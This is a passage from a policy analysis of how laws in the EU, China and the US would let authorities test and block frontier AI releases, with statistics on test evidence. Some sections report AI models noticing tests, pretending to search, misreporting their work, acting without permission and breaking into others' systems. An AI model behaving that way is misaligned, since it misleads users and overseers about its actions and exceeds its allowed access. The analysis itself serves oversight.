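| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer and, usually, outside evaluators; the AI Office may also test | No set period | Release goes ahead | European Commission | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate |
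| China's rules on generative AI (in force) | The developer or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | No set period | Launch waits | Cyberspace Administration | Failure in the security assessment or the regulator's tests |
| American AI Security Act (introduced) | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release goes ahead | The NSA, through recommendations that developers must generally carry out | Abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
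| FRONTIER Act (introduced, under revision) | A licensed private verifier | A report at least every six months | Release does not wait | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint (company proposal) | CAISI | A fixed deadline | Release goes ahead | CAISI may not | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Regular reviews | Release does not wait | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

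### Europe's powers after release

The EU's AI Act lets developers sell general-purpose models without asking permission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 training operations. It must also test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Commission its powers over individual models. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if these do not show whether the developer is complying, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. If a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask for stronger safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

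A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In the earlier invented example, the developer would cooperate if refusing carried a 10% chance of an $800 million penalty. The maximum EU fine would be $800 million for a company with an annual turnover of about $27 billion.

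Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, and must have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception makes the duty depend on how many qualified evaluators are available.

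Developers can release a model in Europe before the AI Office has read the report, so enforcement of testing depends mostly on what the Commission can do later. That may be enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but it works poorly for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

### China's tests before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots. The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

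A national technical standard sets out the assessment and lists 31 risks, most of them about content, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

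Because a developer can train its model on a question bank it wrote itself, officials run their own tests with questions the company has not seen. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, were testing models from large companies and start-ups. An employee of one company said it failed the first time for reasons that were unclear, and needed months of guessing and adjusting to pass.

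China's system shows that a government can put many AI products through a test before launch. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. But most of the assessment measures what a chatbot says to ordinary users rather than whether an agent can break into a company network. A pass mark of 90% would also be much too low for questions about making a biological weapon.

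### Disclosure in the American states

State laws on frontier models rely mainly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, but nobody has to check the report before the model goes on sale. Developers must report serious incidents to the state as well. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar core requirements, and New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

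The federal bills could end or preserve these laws, and could also determine whether states may ever go further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. It defines auditing to include any requirement to obtain approval before releasing a model, so California could not have required such approval to address catastrophic risks. The federal bill does not require approval either.

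Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not released the full revised text by the end of the month.

### An emergency brake in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess the company's safety framework, its management and its handling of risks, including risks from models it uses internally. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the IVO would have another seven to judge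 whether that was enough.

None of this has to happen before a particular release, so an IVO could deliver its report after the model went on sale. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a significant change to a model, but the developer would not have to withhold the model in the meantime.

The power to block belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The process would then work like this:

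1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding with its factual basis and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
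4. The Secretary can renew that order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The first two orders could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days, much longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable to the public. But the developer would know the reason from the start and could ask for a hearing and later go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

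The order would cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the restricted model, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, even where a simple fingerprint would no longer identify them. It could also bind others who knowingly helped the developer keep the model in use, which might include a cloud company.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary's letter in the June action against Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, and a future administration could argue that a restriction on similar grounds had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The courts would have to decide whether the stated ground was the real one.

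Two of the bill's definitions would leave gaps. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate thefts of $10 million might not meet that test, despite causing $10 billion in losses. Officials could also raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to a smaller model that had become dangerous through distillation or heavy use of computing power after training.

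Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of three serious bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

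### Bills that would make developers wait

The American AI Security Act would require the kind of review that is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government did not finish in time, MeriTalk reports.

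Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, and it went to the committees on intelligence and on energy and commerce. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The NSA can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work and might find a model's new abilities useful.

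The bill requires a new review after any substantial modification. A developer that upgraded its model every three months could have a version under review for up to two-thirds of the year. Whether these reviews slowed its releases would depend on how early it could submit a version close enough to the final one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter. Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system under which developers would have to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice, but a developer refused a licence under a statute would know which law it had to satisfy.

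An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would similarly require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal announced the bill in 2025. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has secure computers and staff with clearances. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go further by licensing AI companies as well as their high-risk systems. In late November it was still an outline that had not been introduced as a bill, and it did not define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

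Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

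Through these evaluators, the government might also learn about a dangerous model that the company never intended to sell.

A shutdown power that depends on an incident can easily miss an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would probably not have applied to that break-in.

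The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stricter state laws in place. In September, Senate negotiators were still discussing a draft that would both let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

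### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has supported giving the government power to block models, but the draft bill it circulated to lawmakers would make that power hard to use. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has reached the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties.

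Politico published the draft on 16 October. Three days later, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The comparison with existing law is fair on speed. In June, the Commerce Secretary needed only a letter, whereas under the draft the department would have to prepare a case and convince a judge. But the letter rested on doubtful legal authority, and a court order under a clear statute, though slower to get, would be much harder to overturn.

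Proving the danger is a bigger obstacle than waiting for a judge, because courts can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to. The department would have to show a near-term danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, often from a model that nobody outside the company had used. Registered evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours of finding it, but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* points out that AI companies could pay the evaluators. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June.

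On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. It includes independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Amodei also raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

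### When the tester runs out of time

OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", in early June. It would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could launch it if CAISI missed its deadline. In a critical commentary published two weeks later under the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (Khan, 2026).

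Suppose a law allows 60 days for a review, and the tester has two teams that each need six weeks per model. Three models arrive on the same day, which is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI released three between them on 22 September. The teams finish the first two on day 42 and then start on the third. By day 60 the third model has had 18 days of testing, less than half of what it needs. If the law allows release by default when the 60 days end, the third model goes on sale partly tested. If the developer must wait for testing to finish, the model goes on sale on day 84, and the 24 extra days cost the developer $120 million at the earlier figure of $5 million a day.

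The default rule therefore decides who suffers when the tester has too few staff. With automatic release, the public takes the risk. If the model has to wait, the developer and its customers pay, even if the model is safe. Leaving aside what customers lose, waiting is worth its cost when

*p · s · H > c · t*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* is the chance that the rest of the review would discover this in time to prevent the harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *c* is the cost of a day's delay and *t* is the number of days. If the harm would be $10 billion and the review has a 50% chance of finding the danger, the 24-day wait is worthwhile when *p* is above 2.4%. For a harm of $1 billion, *p* would have to be above 24%. The law has to choose a default before anyone knows *p* for a particular model, but it could make the default depend on early results. A model that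 had failed a quick test in the first week could wait, while one that had passed could go ahead.

Automatic release also gives a developer with something to hide a reason to delay testing. The developer could answer questions late, limit the tester's requests or hand over the model halfway through the review period. A law can remove this incentive by starting the period only when the tester has everything it needs and pausing it when the developer causes a delay. If the review runs late, the law could also allow a limited release, for example to approved partners, while testing continues.

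Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying the US Environmental Protection Agency unless the agency acted. In 2016, Congress changed the law so that the company must wait until the agency has made a decision on the chemical's safety. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had since missed the 90-day target in most of its reviews. The new rule stopped unreviewed chemicals from reaching the market by default, but Congress had not made sure that the agency could finish its reviews on time.

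More AI testing capacity would be a cheap remedy. In the example, a third team would have finished the last model on day 42, and six weeks of one team's work would very likely cost less than $120 million. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does not mention CAISI and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill says about the post. Developers would pay registration fees, but these would cover only the cost of the register.

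Money alone would not be enough, because some dangers have no agreed test. Khan's examples are a model that escapes human control and AI that speeds up its own development. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies it tests, and state laws on the same risks would be overridden. If Congress overrode those laws first, the state rules would be gone before the federal tests existed. Khan also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors, because with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

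### What drug reviewers did near their deadlines

Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for more than 30 years, so there is evidence on how deadlines affect decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the agency aims to decide most applications within a set time, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. If the agency is late, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. But Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, which gives the agency a strong reason to be punctual.

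In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the law had concentrated approvals in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

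Very few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could greatly change the result. FDA staff replied that the researchers had misclassified drugs and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the pattern was still there. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

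Even with perfect data, the deadline might not be the cause. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, which leaves more of the difficult cases until the end, and difficult drugs may cause more problems whenever the agency approves them. Research on a different kind of deadline makes it less likely that difficulty explains all of the problems. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more severe side effects. The timing of a holiday is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review, although companies and reviewers may still choose which applications to finish before it.

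The evidence is strong enough to justify concern, but not to predict how many bad decisions an AI deadline would cause. The drug studies also concern an agency that had to approve or reject each drug. Under automatic release, an AI tester could run out of time without making a decision, which would at least leave a record that the test was unfinished. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a rushed approval would look the same as a careful one. A legislature could reduce the pressure by letting the tester publish an unfinished result with a list of the tests it had not run.

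### An approval system for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report by Cole Salvador, sets out how drug-style approval could work for AI. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator agrees, based on experiments, that it is safe. Salvador would apply this only to the largest AI projects, whose developers would need approval before starting a large training run and again before deployment. Scrutiny would continue after release.

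Requiring approval before training would guard against harm inside the company before the model is sold. But there would be no model to test yet, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's security, its plans and experience with smaller models. If the regulator allowed the training run, it would still need a second approval step before release, because a model's abilities can surprise the people who trained it.

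Salvador identifies five main difficulties. Developers might deploy a model without approval. The regulator would have to define what makes a model ready for deployment, and experiments would have to be reliable enough to show whether a model meets that standard. The regulator would also need a way to screen out safe models before they entered the process, and to keep the burden on developers low. The American bills address the last two difficulties mainly by covering only large developers, large models or the most severe dangers. They have made less progress on experiments, which is one reason several of them stop a model only after somebody has found a danger.

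Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify stopping a model, so a model stays on sale if the evidence is unclear. Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell a drug until it shows that the drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks. AI tests cannot yet prove that a model is safe, so a regulator that applied the drug standard strictly would approve hardly any frontier models, and one that applied it loosely would certify models without being able to establish that they were safe.

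Carpenter, the drug study's lead author, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define. A pill on sale has the same ingredients as the one tested, but a developer can change a model's tools, instructions or safeguards overnight, and customers can build the model into their own products. There is also nobody who can list the possible harms of a general-purpose model with much confidence, or put probabilities on them.

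Drug trials can also more easily use test subjects who resemble future users, because they give the drug to patients with the disease. An AI model's future users include criminals, who deliberately look for whatever the testers missed and share what they find. The people these criminals harm may never have used the model, whereas the main risk of a drug usually falls on the patient who takes it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

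In some ways AI is easier to test than drugs. Testers can run the same model thousands of times, undo everything it did in a sandbox and try again with one detail changed, which a drug company can't do with a patient. These advantages make it possible to test a model in weeks, as the pace of the industry requires. The FDA now aims to review many ordinary drugs in about ten months from when it accepts an application. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in less than three months. At that rate, a developer that waited ten months could have three newer models ready before it was allowed to sell the first.

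## How strong test evidence must be to stop a release

An authority with the legal power to stop a release still has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on what the evidence would show. A test might support one or more of these claims:

1. The model can do something dangerous.
2. Users can get past the safeguards that should stop it.
3. Releasing the model would make harm more likely or more severe than it already is.

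### From ability to added risk

AISI's latest test result is strong evidence of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could get the same help. The network had automated defences but no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

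Blocking a release prevents only the harm that the model would add, so the decision to block depends most on this added risk. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, Anthropic argued that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. A claim of added risk is also the hardest to establish, because testers must compare what people can do with the model to what similar people can do without it.

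Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Such models had outscored experts in tests of biological knowledge, but only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

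The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. A trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. A government could not run even the smaller trial within a 30-day review period.

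Without a trial, testers have to estimate how much a model would increase risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then uses experts' estimates of how a given test score would change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. This makes the assumptions visible, but the link between the score and the harm still depends on expert judgement.

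### Added to what

The risk a model adds, which researchers call marginal risk, depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, and whether a company may include its own. It also warns against including models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then excuse acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

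Even if each new model is compared accurately with existing ones, risk can build up over time. Suppose an authority allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the current risk. After 20 releases that each add 5%, the risk would be about 2.7 times its original level (1.05^20), although no single release broke the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to judging each open-weight release against the last one. An authority could address this by also capping the total risk, but it would then have to measure that total.

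Whether an ability is "already available" also depends on the test. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Kimi K3, the best open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested that month, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. An official could conclude from the easier tasks that a new model as good as the American ones would add little risk, but conclude the opposite from ExploitBench.

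If open-weight models do catch up within months, blocking a closed model mostly delays access to its capabilities. That delay can still help a hospital a great deal if it needs to repair its software.

### When a test raises the alarm

Suppose 1 model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

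| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too dangerous to release | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe enough to release | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous. The test is usually right about any given model, but safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so it produces more false alarms than correct flags.

If a second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 81% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous, compared with 5% of those that fail the first. Two tests that use the same method will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

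False alarms are much rarer when a tester can demonstrate the danger directly, for example with a working attack. Most of those that remain would come from wrongly judging that criminals could get the same result from the released model and couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

### When a test finds nothing

If a safeguard's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For a large number of attempts, *n*, with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly *3/n*.

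A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 attempts can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. Even at $10 per attempt, the test would cost $30 million.

The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real use. Criminals look for the requests most likely to work and share the ones that do, so their success rate could be much higher than the limit the tester calculated. A clean result also means less if the developer trained the model on the test or the token budget was too small.

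### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested how well some kinds of bad behaviour can be predicted. Researchers took recent conversations with one model, removed the last answer and had the next model write a new one before its release. They counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new answers, such as lying about the use of tools, and compared the rates with those seen after release. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted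 as 15.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the simulation did much better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before and which the company relies on for launch decisions. For the 13 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, while the usual tests did so in 7, about as well as tossing a coin. Models also recognised the simulation as a test less often. When asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9% of ordinary ones but labelled only about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, much the same share as for real conversations.

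The simulation's forecasts still contained large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. If a law had allowed no more than 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and broken the limit afterwards. Averaged over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

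OpenAI also warns that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The method works best for common faults, but the authority in most of the American bills would be looking for rare disasters. Outside testers are also at a disadvantage because they don't have the company's recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on an older public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's own data.

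### The probability that justifies blocking

Since the evidence is uncertain, an authority has to compare the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the added harm if the authority releases a dangerous model, and *W* the loss if it blocks a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p·H*, and blocking it has an expected cost of *(1 − p)·W*. Blocking is justified when

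*p > W / (W + H)*

Suppose that blocking a safe model would waste $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one would cause $10 billion in added harm. The authority should then block the model if *p* is above about 17%. The flagged model in the earlier example has a *p* of 32%, so the authority should block it even though it is probably safe. If the added harm were only $2 billion, because criminals could do most of the damage with other models anyway, the threshold would rise to 50% and the authority should allow the model to go on sale.

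These are costs to society, so *W* includes what customers lose as well as the developer's profit. A temporary block also costs much less than a permanent one. At the earlier figure of $5 million a day, a two-week delay for a second test would cost the developer $70 million, far less than the cost of either mistake.

The threshold for stopping a release is also lower when more harm would happen before anyone could intervene. It is therefore lower for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. The table keeps the other figures the same.

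| Form of release | Share of the $10 billion harm that happens | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with quick detection and withdrawal | 10% | 67% |
| Hosted, with slow detection | 50% | 29% |
| Downloadable weights | 100% | 17% |

The model with a 32% chance of being dangerous could therefore go on sale through a well-monitored hosted service, but its weights should stay private. Hosting doesn't help with every danger, because withdrawing a model after it has helped someone start an epidemic would not stop the epidemic.

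Waiting also costs less for open weights if the developer can sell hosted access in the meantime and publish the weights later. If holding back the weights cost only $200 million, the threshold for withholding them would fall to about 2%.

Developers already partly take this difference into account. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that OpenAI paid more attention to added risk when it released gpt-oss because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. The company compared the model with others already available and concluded that it would add little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, but notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with those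 already available.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose the threshold for stopping a release is 17%, but the evidence only narrows *p* to between 5% and 40%. The model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

A developer would usually try to prove that a system is safe enough for a particular use with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how one might look. The developer estimates how long it takes someone to cause a certain harm today and how many people would be willing to spend that long. Then it estimates how much time the model would save them, after allowing for the effort of getting past its safeguards. The developer has to show that the resulting increase in expected harm is small enough.

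The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they control the evidence. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could improve its chances of releasing it by giving testers less time. The developer also profits from the release, while other people bear much of the risk.

American drug law moved in this direction after two drug disasters. In 1937, a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people after the company that made it checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but *Certified Safe* points out that the FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the second disaster, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials of safety and effectiveness.

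There are also good reasons to make the regulator prove its case. A strict demand for proof of safety, like drug-style approval, would block nearly every frontier model. It would also let officials delay a company they disliked by asking for more evidence. The company making the safety case wants approval and can choose the baseline and the experts, and a small company may not be able to afford the work.

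The burden of proof could instead shift from the regulator to the developer as evidence comes in. The regulator would first have to show that the model has a dangerous ability and that its safeguards don't hold, which testers can often do within weeks. The developer would then have to show that the release would add little risk. If the model's weights were to be released openly, the regulator wouldn't have to show that the safeguards fail, because users can remove them. This approach would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and the government would have to tell the developer something about the attackers it was worried about.

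A favourable finding shouldn't last forever, whoever has the burden of proof. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to let the conclusion lapse when any of them stops being true. For example, a safety case that relied on a particular filter would expire if the developer weakened that filter.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in the company's own tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

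Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but fell short on safety. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and with the company's own standard, and treated a decline as reason enough to stop the release. It didn't have to show that the model would cause a disaster, or that releasing it would add to the risk from other companies' models.

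The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of a test, even without a regulator's order. But customers would have noticed this fault, since few people want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The company might decide differently about a model that served its customers well and was dangerous only to other people.

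OpenAI also gave up less by blocking the release than it would have by abandoning the technology. It kept the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to find the cause of the problem and train the model to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

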